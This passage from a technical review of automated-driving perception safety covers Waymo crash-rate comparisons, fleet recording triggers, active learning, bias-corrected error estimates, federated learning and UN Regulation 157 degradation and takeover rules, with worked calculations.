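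Perren and colleagues state that nobody has yet established that leading indicators predict crashes for automated vehicles, and that nobody can do so before deployment. They therefore want data collection to begin early, so that regulators can later check which indicators rose before crashes did. Evidence from human drivers may not apply to automated vehicles. A person who often brakes hard may be inattentive, while an automated car may brake hard because its perception is good and its planner is cautious.

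An indicator can improve as safety gets worse. If a new detector misses more pedestrians, the car brakes for fewer of them, so the number of hard-braking events falls. A near-miss count based on the car's own perception has the same weakness, because the car calculates no time to collision for a cyclist it hasn't detected. Perren and colleagues recommend also using police reports, public reports and incident investigations, since these include events that the vehicle may fail to detect.

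### Robotaxi crashes compared with human driving

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for statistical comparisons of injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's driving without a human behind the wheel through January 2025. It uses crash reports that US rules require Waymo to file and compares them with a human benchmark matched to the same locations, road types and vehicle types.

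The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 96% fewer such crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 87 to 99%. Crashes of this type in which an airbag deployed were down by 91%, with an interval from 76 to 98%. The intervals are wide because few crashes occurred. If a benchmark predicts 50 crashes and the fleet has 2, the reduction is 96%, with an interval of about 86 to 99.5%. Waymo also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and was not significantly worse than the benchmark in any crash type studied.

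Waymo employees wrote the study, and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crash reports more easily than the mileage or the choice of benchmark. People also don't report every injury crash to the police, so the rate for human drivers is partly an estimate. Underreporting alone is unlikely to explain the result at junctions, because the reduction there would still be 94% if the true human rate were a third lower than the benchmark.

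A bigger question is which human driver to compare with. Perren and colleagues report that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should match a competent and careful driver or merely be safer than the average one. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In Great Britain, impairment or distraction contributed to 17% of the collisions in 2020 for which police recorded causes. A careful driver would therefore be a harder standard to meet, but using it probably wouldn't reverse a difference of 90%.

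The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's website reported 127 million miles up to September 2025. At the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25% chance of recording none.

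The miles were also driven with many software versions, mostly on city streets in places with little snow. They support the claim that Waymo's service has caused fewer injuries than human driving in those places, but they provide hardly any evidence about another manufacturer's motorway function or about how often Waymo's perception misses an object without consequences.

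## Choosing which field data to record and learn from

When perception misses an object without causing a crash, there is no crash report, so engineers can find the error only in a recording. They have to decide what to record before they know where the errors are.

### Why a fleet cannot upload everything

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, list vehicles with up to 12 cameras of 8 to 32 megapixels each. Seven cameras of 8 megapixels, taking 30 images a second at 1.5 bytes per pixel, produce

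7 × 8,000,000 × 1.5 × 30 = 2.5 billion bytes per second,

or about 9 terabytes an hour. A lidar that measures 2.6 million points a second at 16 bytes each adds 42 megabytes a second. If compression shrinks the video by a factor of 50 and the lidar data by a factor of 4, the car still produces 61 megabytes a second, or 219 gigabytes an hour.

Uploading the data from one hour of driving over a mobile connection at 50 megabits a second would take almost ten hours. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, the manufacturer would receive 22 petabytes daily. People could not label all this data either, because the seven cameras take 756,000 images an hour, and labeling them at one minute each would take 12,600 hours.

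Abbaspour and colleagues cite a figure of over 9 billion miles of driving data taken in by Tesla's system. At 30 mph and the camera rate above, recording every mile would produce about 54 exabytes of compressed video, so the figure presumably counts miles driven rather than recordings kept.

*Potenziale für industrieübergreifendes Flottenlernen*, a 2021 German white paper on fleet learning by Hesse and Peylo, describes how test fleets store data on drives instead of sending it over the network. Technicians install the drives and swap them regularly, sometimes at a mobile server near the test route. This isn't practical for customers' cars, which need a trigger, a rule the vehicle uses to select which moments to keep.

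Compression can also remove evidence. A distant car in fog is a few grey pixels on a grey background, and video compression tends to discard such detail. Abbaspour and colleagues accept lossy compression if a model trained on the compressed data performs as well as one trained on the original data, and they recommend separate tests on rare, safety-critical cases.

### One event from trigger to release

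Suppose the car from the earlier fog example approaches at 70 km/h instead of 100. The radar picks up an echo at 91 metres, but the fusion software ignores it until the camera confirms it at 50 metres. The car brakes hard and stops just in time.

The hard braking triggers the computer to save a clip. The event of interest happened two seconds earlier, so the car needs a buffer, a memory that always holds the last 30 seconds of data by overwriting older data. The computer saves the 15 seconds before the trigger and the 5 seconds after it. The clip takes up 1.2 gigabytes, and the car uploads it in a little over three minutes.

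Software on the server filters the clips, because most hard braking has ordinary causes, such as a traffic light or another driver cutting in. In the process that Hesse and Peylo describe, the manufacturer also compares new recordings with the scenarios it already has, so that non-critical situations don't accumulate in the training data.

A person labelling the frames from 91 metres may see only grey. But the stopped car is easy to recognise in the last frames, and software can follow its track back and label it in the earlier ones. The tracker in the vehicle can't do this because it has no access to future frames. *MotionSync* (2026) tested automatic labels with and without this kind of correction from later frames. When people had labelled only 10% of the data, the correction alone raised the accuracy of a detector trained on the labels by 3.3 points, compared with differences of about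 0.3 points between repeated training runs.

Errors in automatic labels can also carry over into the next version of the model. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore recommend using a second model to search for labelling errors and having people review difficult scenes, such as those in bad weather. Even people disagree about such scenes, and Czarnecki notes in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* that a reliable label may need as many as six independent votes.

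Engineers then retrain the network on the clip, on similar clips and on plenty of ordinary driving. In regression testing, they run the old and new versions on the same test recordings and look for anything that has become worse. All the frames of one clip must go into either the training data or the test data, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Recordings from the same place must also be kept together. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of networks that draw road maps, in which scores fell significantly when the training and test data came from different locations.

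If the new version passes, it runs in shadow mode. Customers' cars feed it live sensor data, but the old version continues to drive. Whenever the two versions disagree about an object within the braking distance, the car saves a clip. Shadow mode tests the new network on far more roads than any test set covers, without putting anyone at risk. It needs spare computing power, and it can't reveal an object that both versions miss. Because the car follows the old version's decisions, shadow mode also can't show how a drive would have continued if the new version had braked, a limitation that matters more for a planner than for a detector.

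In a staged release, the manufacturer first lets the new version control a small part of the fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day for a week without a dangerous error, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section gives an upper limit of about one dangerous error per 2,300 hours. A staged release can therefore catch frequent new errors before they reach every car, but not rare ones.

### What each trigger misses

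| Trigger | The car records when | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | a score or its spread crosses a limit | ambiguous objects | confident errors, objects without a box |
| Sensor disagreement | two sensors report different objects | obstacles that one sensor overlooks | errors that the sensors share, misread signs |
| Driver intervention | a human brakes, steers or switches off | errors that alarm a person | errors that nobody notices |
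| Hard braking | deceleration exceeds a limit | late detections, false obstacles | objects for which the car never brakes |
| Novelty | the input resembles little in the training data | unfamiliar vehicles, animals or weather | errors in familiar scenes |
| Search for similar scenes | the scene resembles a known failure | more examples of that failure | failures that nobody has found yet |

These triggers need strict limits. The monitor in the earlier example, which raised 360 false alarms an hour, would save two hours of 20-second clips for every hour of driving. A daily quota per car reduces the amount of data, but a car that uses up its quota in the morning won't record anything if it meets fog that evening.

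In *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, a report from the EU-funded AITHENA project, Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) say road authorities should collect data on disengagements. Many disengagements do not indicate a problem with the system, because people also take over when they are impatient or want to use a different exit. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, though remote staff or passengers may report some problems.

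Search works best with a network that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, as in the selection system that Abbaspour and colleagues describe. An engineer can enter "stopped car in fog" and get the closest matches from the archive. To collect more examples, the manufacturer can send the description to the fleet as a temporary trigger.

None of the six triggers reliably catches a high-confidence error that no sensor contradicts. For example, a person might be standing close beside a broken-down car on the hard shoulder on a clear day. The camera network draws one box around both and scores it 0.97 as a car. The lidar software merges their points into one object, and the radar picks up a single echo. The sensor results match, the scene looks familiar, and the vehicle drives past without braking. The error matters because the next person in that position may step into the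 lane.

Hesse and Peylo give an example of the opposite error, in which a car reacts to people on an advertising poster as if they were standing at the roadside. They write that such cases are usually found only afterwards, when programmers go through the recordings by hand. A larger network on the server could do part of that work, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. But it can only examine what the cars have recorded, so the fleet also has to record some driving even when nothing has triggered a recording.

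### Choosing what to label

Even with strict triggers, a fleet sends more recordings than people can label. In active learning, engineers use the current network to help choose which recordings people label. They train the network on a small labelled set, then use a selection rule to pick the next batch for labelling. They repeat the labelling, training and selection until the labelling budget runs out. Czarnecki names four criteria for selecting recordings: uncertainty, coverage and diversity, the cost of collection and labelling, and the risk involved.

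Meier, Günther and colleagues (2025), in *IDEAL-M3D*, use a rule based on diversity for detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera. The network describes each object *x* by a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The score of an unlabelled object is its distance to the nearest labelled object *z*,

score(*x*) = min ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)‖,

and the object with the highest score is labelled next. With a single number per object, labelled objects might lie at 0 and 10 and unlabelled ones at 4, 5 and 13. Their scores are 4, 5 and 3, so the rule picks the object at 5. The score of its neighbour at 4 then drops to 1, and the next choice is 13. The rule thus avoids paying for two nearly identical objects.

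The full method combines distances from three different networks with a general description of the object's appearance. It selects single objects for labelling instead of whole images, so annotators don't have to label many similar objects, such as a row of parked cars. Meier and colleagues found that selection by uncertainty performed worse because it kept choosing distant objects, whose depth is hard to estimate and from which the detector learned little. However, their own method selects only from objects the network has already detected, so it cannot select any that the network missed.

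*Diffusion-Driven Two-Stage Active Learning for Low-Budget Semantic Segmentation* (2025) combines the two criteria for networks that assign a class to every pixel. It selects pixels for diversity first and for uncertainty in later rounds. The table compares its results with those of the other methods.

| Method | Data | Human labels used | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAL-M3D | KITTI | 60% of objects | 100% |
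| IDEAL-M3D | Waymo | 25% | over 95% |
| IDEAL-M3D | Rope3D, roadside cameras | 25% | over 97% |
| MotionSync, with automatic labels | Waymo | 25% | 96.9% |
| Two-stage selection | several image datasets | about 1 to 3 pixels per image | 80% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and detectors differ. The pixel figure also overstates the work saved, since a person still has to open and understand an image before labelling a single pixel. More importantly for safety, the accuracies are averages, so they don't show whether a detector that reaches 95% of full accuracy has lost a little everywhere or a great deal on wheelchair users at night.

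Some difficult scenes are also poor training data. In *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people sort roadside camera images into clear and ambiguous ones. With the same labelling budget and mix of classes, detectors trained on the ambiguous images were less accurate for cars and pedestrians than those trained on the clear images, and about equally accurate for cyclists. Their method therefore gives priority to images in which the network is confident about depth, then balances the classes and varies scene layout.

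For a vehicle fleet, that preference could backfire, since it would tend to reject the fog clip. The fixed cameras that Mao and colleagues studied had no second view to settle what an object was. A car gets a second view as it drives up to the object, and it also has radar and perhaps lidar. A manufacturer could check whether these resolve the ambiguity and discard the clip only if they don't.

### How selection distorts the evidence

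Training data should contain a larger share of rare cases than ordinary driving does. Wijbenga and colleagues report that in the AITHENA project, under-represented classes such as cyclists and rare traffic signals consistently caused detection errors, and more balanced data helped more than small changes to the network. But if fog makes up 2% of driving and 40% of the training clips, the network may learn that faint grey shapes are usually cars and produce too many car detections in clear weather. Confidence scores calibrated on the selected clips will also be wrong for ordinary roads.

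The effect of selective recording on reliability estimates is easier to calculate. Suppose a fleet's driving is divided into a million 20-second scenes, of which 1,000 contain a perception error. The triggers record 10,000 scenes, including 600 of those with errors. The error rate in the recordings is 6%, 60 times the true rate of 0.1%. Dividing the 600 by all million scenes gives 0.06%, which is too low because the triggers missed the other 400 scenes with errors.

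A random sample corrects this. Suppose the cars also record one in 99 of the remaining 990,000 scenes, chosen by a random number and not by anything that happens on the road. These 10,000 scenes will contain about four of the 400 missing errors. Each recorded error then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

error rate = (1/*N*) Σ *e_i*/*p_i*

Here *N* is the number of scenes driven, *e_i* is 1 if recorded scene *i* contains an error and 0 otherwise, and *p_i* is the probability that the fleet records such a scene. *p_i* is 1 for triggered scenes and 1/99 for randomly recorded scenes. The estimate is (600 + 4 × 99)/1,000,000, or almost exactly 0.1%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.07% to 0.16%, because the random sample contains only four errors.

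The four errors are also useful as examples of what the triggers miss. The person beside the broken-down car could be among them. To recognise such errors, people have to label the random scenes without relying on the detector's output.

The correction works only if every scene has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. This condition fails when a car loses its clips in areas without mobile coverage or an owner refuses to share data. The manufacturer should therefore record every change to the triggers and quotas, and count the clips that never arrive. It should also reserve part of the random sample for testing, since training on all of it would leave no unbiased test data.

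### Why every car gets the same fixed version

Abbaspour and colleagues, and Hesse and Peylo, both describe processes in which the network learns on the manufacturer's servers and the cars receive a finished version that stays the same until the next update. The servers have the computing power and the labels, and engineers can test each version thoroughly before releasing it. Every car running that version also contributes evidence about the same system.

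If each car adjusted its own network while driving, a fleet of 100,000 cars would soon have 100,000 different networks, and tests of one would be weak evidence about the others. Without people to label its recordings, each car would also have to learn from its own output. A network that misses people beside parked cars would then be trained as if those outputs were correct, which would reinforce the error.

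Approval rules don't fit a car that updates its own network. Wijbenga and colleagues point out that type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before sale, assumes a static and fully validated system. To approve learning in the vehicle, an authority would have to assess the learning procedure as well as the network. It would also need limits on what may change, a test that the car runs before using the new network, and a way to return to the old one.

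Regulation is incomplete even for centrally trained updates. UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates requires manufacturers to identify the systems an update could affect, but according to Wijbenga and colleagues, it does not require them to analyse how the update might change a trained network's behaviour.

That analysis matters because an update can fix one failure and cause another. Abbaspour and colleagues refer to this as the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. A network uses the same internal weights for all objects, so training that changes its response to one kind also changes its response to others. In the fog example, the retrained fusion network may rely more on a lone radar echo from a stationary object. Metal bridges and manhole covers also produce such echoes, so the car may brake for them on a clear day.

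An improved overall score can hide new misses. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 10,000 test objects and the new one misses 80. The new version may have fixed 50 misses and added 30, and if most of the 30 are cyclists at dusk, the update has made the car more dangerous for them. When engineers compare the two versions object by object, they should therefore judge each new miss by the harm it could cause.

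Results for small groups are still uncertain. If the test set contains 200 cyclists at dusk and the new version misses 16 of them where the old version missed 10, chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer would need more recordings of cyclists at dusk before release, and active learning or search can find them. The manufacturer should also keep the old version ready in case the staged release reveals a new failure.

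### Keeping track of the data

An engineer investigating why an update made things worse needs to know which data went into it. Wijbenga and colleagues want authorities to require dataset versioning, records of where data came from, drift detection and continuous model monitoring for safety-critical AI. Every dataset would have a Data Card, a standard document on its origin, processing, limitations and likely biases. Manufacturers would store the training and test data and give authorities access to them.

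The AITHENA report also recommends that vehicles log the uncertainty of their perception, much as an event data recorder stores the seconds before a crash. These proposals are based on the project's experience, and the report doesn't test whether Data Cards reduce errors. Without such records, though, an investigator could hardly trace an error back to its data.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm turn the general demands of ISO/PAS 8800 into requirements that software can check. Their framework covers a dataset's requirements, design, collection, verification, validation and maintenance. It uses properties from the standard such as completeness (the data cover the intended conditions) and independence (no information leaks from the training data into the test data). At each stage, engineers look for gaps. For instance, applying guide words such as "no" and "less" can reveal that the data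 lack pedestrians at night.

One example requirement is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. This check detects a broken labelling process, but 10,000 labelled images of the same sunny street would pass. Another requirement limits the dataset to pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. This limit makes labels more reliable, but it excludes cases such as a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car, which are among the most important for a detector to handle. The manufacturer would have to cover such cases with another dataset or safety measure.

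For maintenance, the framework combines quick and slow signals. Vehicles can immediately report changes in confidence or in the network's internal values, because neither needs labels. Labelled samples arrive later and show whether accuracy has actually fallen.

### Privacy and learning without uploads

Cameras on cars also record the faces, number plates and homes of people who never agreed to it. Hesse and Peylo note that any processing of personal data needs a legal basis, including anonymising it. Anonymisation is irreversible, whereas pseudonymisation replaces names or numbers with codes that someone with the key can reverse. Blurring faces or replacing them with artificial ones protects people, but Wijbenga and colleagues warn that it may reduce the accuracy of models trained on the images. A detector could, for example, learn to associate blurred faces with pedestrians.

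Wijbenga and colleagues recommend clear consent procedures for drivers, passengers and bystanders, and a data protection officer for every operator. But a pedestrian probably can't give meaningful consent to being recorded by a passing car. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can also ask a company to delete their data, but an investigator may later need that data to trace an error in a software version trained on it.

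Random clips are harder to justify than clips of near misses, because their safety purpose is less obvious and they show people on an ordinary street where nothing happened. The manufacturer has to explain that it cannot measure missed pedestrians without random clips, and should keep them short, few and well protected.

Federated learning avoids uploading the images. Each car trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends only the changes in the weights. A server averages the changes from many cars to produce a new common version. For a network with 50 million weights at four bytes each, one set of changes takes 200 megabytes, about a sixth of the fog clip. The manufacturer can still test the result and release it as a fixed version, so all cars can run the same network.

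The main difficulty is again labels, because no one in the car annotates the images. Later frames can supply some labels, but not for objects that the car never detects. Engineers also can't look at the images behind a new error. A manipulated car can also corrupt the shared network. If 1,000 cars have equal weight, it can multiply its change by 1,000 so that averaging doesn't dilute it, unless the server limits the size of each contribution. Wijbenga and colleagues support federated learning with encryption, provided that it doesn't make the results worse.

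### Sharing rare cases between manufacturers

A single manufacturer may never record some rare cases, such as a kangaroo on a German road. Hesse and Peylo therefore propose a common platform that collects real and simulated examples of rare cases from many companies. A manufacturer or supplier would upload its model, and the platform would test it on the collection and return a robustness rating. The company would not see the test images, which limits access to personal data. Later, the platform could also retrain models and distribute certified updates.

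A neutral body, such as a road authority or a technical inspection organisation, would run the platform, charge a small fee per test and award a seal to robust models. The platform could give smaller suppliers access to cases they could not collect themselves.

The technical obstacle is that raw data depend on the sensors that recorded them. A recording from a roof-mounted lidar may be of little use for a car with a lidar in its bumper, and Hesse and Peylo leave open how well such data transfer. A written description, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry in rain", works for any car but provides no images for training a detector. Simulation can turn the description into images for a particular set of sensors, and these can be used for training if they are realistic enough. The platform also couldn't test models that run only on special hardware.

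Companies also have commercial reasons not to take part. Hesse and Peylo expect them to fear that others will spy on or copy their models, and that a competitor will get a better rating. Rare cases are also expensive to collect, so a company with a large fleet would give away an advantage by sharing them and might receive little in return. Its lawyers may worry that a shared recording proves the company knew about a weakness.

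The German inspection company TÜV SÜD started a similar initiative, OpenGenesis, in 2019, but according to Hesse and Peylo it lacked strong backers among manufacturers and suppliers from the beginning. They think the industry is more likely to join if authorities demand the platform's ratings, for example as a basis for approval.

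## Deciding on board when to restrict or stop automated driving

A retrained network may take months to reach customers' cars. Until then, each car runs the version it has, even in conditions where that version performs badly. When an on-board monitor indicates that perception has become unreliable, the software has only seconds to decide whether to continue, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or stop.

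### From a larger gap to a stop in the lane

Function degradation means deliberately reducing what the automated function does. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. Every response still requires some perception.

| Response | What the vehicle does | Perception it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | Drops back from the vehicle ahead | Lane, obstacles, distance and speed of the vehicle ahead |
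| Lower speed | Drives slowly enough to stop within a shorter detection range | Lane and all obstacles within that range |
| Fewer manoeuvres | Stays in its lane and doesn't overtake | Lane and traffic ahead, less to the side and rear |
| Refusal to activate | Leaves the driving to the human | Enough to recognise unsuitable conditions |
| Takeover request | Drives on until the human responds | Almost everything, for ten seconds or more |
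| Stop at a safe place | Moves to the hard shoulder, for example, and stops | Lane, obstacles, free space at the stopping place, traffic beside and behind |
| Stop in lane | Brakes to a standstill where it is | A safe path and obstacles within the braking distance |

A larger gap to the car ahead gives the system more time if it detects that car's braking late, but doesn't help if it fails to detect a stationary car. Refusing to activate the function has little downside because the human is already driving, but this is no longer an option once the function is on.

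The safer stopping place requires more perception. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does other things. If such a system changes lanes in order to stop and its rear sensors detect nothing, it must assume that a car is approaching at the edge of their range. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, the assumed speed is 160 km/h. The approaching driver should not have to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. If the automated car is moving to a slower lane at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 22.2 m/s, and the rear sensors must cover

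22.2 × 0.4 + 22.2²/(2 × 3.7) + 22.2 × 0.5 = 87 metres.

The last term is the half-second gap that must remain between the two cars. A car whose rear sensors are covered in dirt may therefore have to stop in its lane even though the hard shoulder next to it is empty.

### Speed and detection range

While the car is moving, it must be able to stop for a stationary obstacle that it detects at the limit of its range *R*. At speed *v*, it covers *vt* during the reaction time *t* and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at *a*, so

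*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *R*

and the highest permissible speed is

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car at 130 km/h needs 18 metres to react and 163 metres to brake, or 181 metres in total. If fog reduces the detection range to 80 metres, the formula gives a maximum speed of 23.4 m/s, or about 84 km/h. The next table shows how much the result depends on the deceleration.

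| Detection range | Braking at 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s², slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 131 km/h | 118 km/h | 94 km/h |
| 80 m | 93 km/h | 84 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 65 km/h | 53 km/h |

Regulation 157 assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s². It requires a forward detection range of 150 metres for a top speed of 130 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 46 metres for speeds up to 60 km/h. Above 60 km/h, these ranges leave roughly half a second to react before braking. A car that only just meets the requirement at 130 km/h has no margin on a wet road, so the regulation also requires the system to lower its maximum speed when the actual detection range or braking ability is worse than assumed.

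The detection range must be the distance at which the system reliably detects the object in question. A system may detect a lorry at 200 metres but a lost tyre only at 60. The United Nations definition accounts for sensor deterioration over the vehicle's life, and testers check the declared range on a track with a road user, which leaves some doubt about smaller obstacles. The reaction time must also include the frames that the tracker needs to confirm an object. The formula doesn't cover an oncoming car in the wrong lane, which shortens the available distance by moving towards the vehicle.

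As in the earlier fog example, the car has to reach the lower speed before its sensor range shrinks. Slowing from 130 to 84 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 3.2 seconds and 95 metres, so a weather warning or a message from a vehicle ahead would help by giving it time to slow down.

### Keeping track of what the vehicle can do

To determine which responses are still possible, the planner needs more detail than a single value for perception quality. A capability graph, also known as a skill graph, provides that detail. Each node represents an ability, such as changing lanes, and arrows link it to the abilities and components it depends on. Monitors supply current values for the components, from which software calculates the values of the abilities. An ability is only as good as its worst input if it needs them all, but it can use the best input if any one is enough.

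In the fog bank, the radar may still detect vehicles at 150 metres, but the camera detects lane markings, people and lost cargo only up to 50 metres. Radar can miss a person or a tyre, so the car needs both sensors to stop for any obstacle. This limits the range for that ability to 50 metres and the car's speed to 65 km/h. Driving at 65 km/h also makes it harder to move to the slower lane, because the closing speed in the calculation above rises to 26.4 m/s and the rear sensors must cover 114 metres instead of 87. If the rear radar reaches only 90 metres, the graph shows this lane change as unavailable. If the camera fails completely, the graph shows that the car can no longer follow lane markings, however well the radar works.

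The rule of using the best input assumes that the software can identify which sensor is reliable. If the monitors miss a problem, the graph will show an ability that the car no longer has.

A few operating modes are easier to test than a planner that responds to every small change in the graph, because developers would have to test a huge number of combinations for such a planner. Each mode has a maximum speed, a list of permitted manoeuvres and a minimum value for every ability it uses. When a monitor's signal lowers a value below the minimum, the system switches to the least restrictive mode it can still support. However, having few modes makes the car drive slower than necessary. If the normal mode requires a range of 181 metres and the next one 80 metres, a car with a range of 150 metres is limited to 84 km/h, although the formula would allow 118 km/h.

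Peng and colleagues describe two early systems of this kind. In 2012, the Stadtpilot project, which aimed to automate driving on the inner ring road of Braunschweig, proposed a monitoring system that used measurements such as rainfall, temperature and wheel speeds to trigger degradation. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed a supervisory layer that narrows the operational design domain (ODD) during the drive when the system loses a capability. Peng and colleagues object that neither system addresses the weaknesses of trained algorithms, which can make errors even when every component is working.

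### A simpler controller in reserve

In some modes, a fallback controller replaces the main planner. Developers keep this controller simple enough to verify, for instance by proving that it brakes in time for every obstacle on its object list. The fallback takes over before any planner step that would leave it unable to stop the car safely.

The proof assumes that the object list is correct. If the list is empty because perception missed a stationary car, the verified controller won't brake. The fallback therefore needs perception that doesn't fail together with the main system and has enough range for the car's speed. Assuming braking at 4 m/s², a range of 60 metres lets the fallback take over safely at up to 72 km/h. At 100 km/h, it would need 110 metres. If the range is too short, the car has to drive more slowly even when the main system is working well, or the fallback has to use obstacles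 that the main system detected before it failed.

Aslam and colleagues plan several levels of fallback for their Connected Dependability Cage. If one of several perception models disagrees with the others, the system excludes it and continues with the rest. If the scene is unfamiliar, the system switches to the rule-based lidar perception described earlier, and the car either continues under restrictions or stops. The design also uses a smaller safety zone in degraded modes, because a slower car needs less space. This reduces irrelevant alarms but is safe only once the car has slowed down. The car-park tests did not distinguish between modes, so this part of the design is untested.

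### When a fallback is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that continuing leads to a harmful event, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected loss from continuing is *pL*. A fallback costs *c* every time the system uses it, and it leaves a loss *R* in the cases where continuing would have caused the event. Its expected loss is *c* + *pR*, so it is better when

*pL* > *c* + *pR*, or *p* > *c*/(*L* − *R*).

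This holds only if *L* is greater than *R*. If stopping leaves the car in as much danger as driving on, no value of *p* justifies stopping.

The same calculation can compare several fallbacks with each other. The losses in the next table are invented and have no particular unit.

| Option | Cost every time | Loss if the event would have happened | Best option when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.02% |
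| Slow down | 0.1 | 500 | 0.02% to 0.63% |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | 2 | 200 | 0.63% to 12% |
| Stop in lane at once | 20 | 50 | above 12% |

Stopping on the hard shoulder, for example, becomes better than slowing down when the probability of a crash exceeds (2 − 0.1)/(500 − 200) = 0.63%. With these figures, a stop in the lane leaves the smallest loss because it is the quickest response, but its high cost makes it worthwhile only when a crash is fairly likely.

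*p* is the probability of harm, which is usually much lower than the probability that perception is wrong. If only 1 alarm in 100 is true, as in the earlier monitor example, and 1 in 10 true alarms would lead to a crash, *p* is 0.1% after an alarm. According to the table, the vehicle should then slow down but not stop. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it triggers only mild responses.

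Stopping in live traffic is dangerous mainly because of the vehicles behind. A car that stops in its lane in dense fog becomes the kind of obstacle its own perception failed to detect. The drivers behind may see no more than 50 metres ahead, and a driver who gets out of the stopped car to look for the fault is in even more danger. If many vehicles stop at once, they can also block the road for emergency services.

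The threshold is also sensitive to errors in the estimated cost. If a stop in the lane costs 100 instead of 20, it is the best option only when *p* exceeds 65%.

In practice, the manufacturer sets these values, even if its engineers never write them down as numbers. Regulation 157 requires a stopping place that reduces the risk as much as the circumstances allow, but it doesn't specify how to weigh risk to passengers against risk to the drivers behind. Frequent stops annoy customers, which gives the manufacturer a reason to set a high threshold. It also has a reason to set a low one, because it may be blamed for a crash while the system is driving, whereas the driver behind may be blamed for a crash into a stopped car. Manufacturers should therefore state their assumptions about *p*, *c*, *L* and *R* in the safety case, so that the approval authority can challenge them.

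### Switching back

A system with a single threshold can switch back and forth between modes. If the threshold is 80 metres and visibility stays at 80 metres, random variation will put about half of the visibility estimates below the threshold. With one independent estimate per second, the mode would change about 30 times a minute, and the car would keep braking and accelerating.

Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. The system could reduce speed as soon as the range falls below 80 metres, but return to normal only after the range has stayed above 100 metres for 20 seconds. The car then drives more slowly than necessary for a while after the fog clears, which is usually acceptable because restoring a mode too early is more dangerous than restoring it too late. The system should also require evidence of recovery, such as new detections at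 long range, because the absence of alarms on an empty road is weak evidence.

Regulation 157 is stricter about switching back. Once the system issues a takeover request, the request stays in force until the driver takes control or the stopping manoeuvre begins, even if the fog thins. Under the 2023 text, the driver must restart the engine after such a stop before reactivating the system. This prevents a quick return to automated driving but doesn't show that perception has recovered.

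For vehicles without a driver, Aslam and colleagues propose a remote control centre. Its staff can change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, drive the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the vehicle only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved. Such a centre can help a stopped vehicle, but an operator is unlikely to react in time to a stationary car that appears 50 metres ahead.

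### Handing over to a human

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and specifies how it proceeds:

1. The system issues the request as soon as it detects a failure or an unplanned event, such as bad weather. It also switches off films and other entertainment on the car's built-in screens.
2. It continues to drive. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because of an obstacle.
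3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more urgent and adds a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may start immediately.
5. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until the car stops. It then switches itself off.

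At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down during the request covers 361 metres in the first ten seconds. Braking takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system therefore has to keep driving for at least 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request, which is more than three times the forward detection range that the regulation requires.

Driving simulator studies suggest that people need five to ten seconds to take over reliably. Real drivers may take longer, because study participants expect something to happen and are less likely to be asleep. Road test records don't settle the question. Peng and colleagues cite reports of 3,695 takeovers from Californian road tests in 2020. They attribute 90% of these to functional insufficiencies in the software, and 14% of that group to perception. But test drivers are trained to watch the road all the time, so their takeovers are weak evidence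 of how a level 3 driver who is reading would respond.

The car must also check that a driver is available. Under United Nations rules, it must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within another 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds and receive the request only after 45 seconds.

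When a driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the steering wheel, the system also checks that the driver is paying attention before it switches off. It may count the driver as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. This check detects where the driver is looking, but someone who has just looked up from a book may not yet have noticed the car in the next lane.

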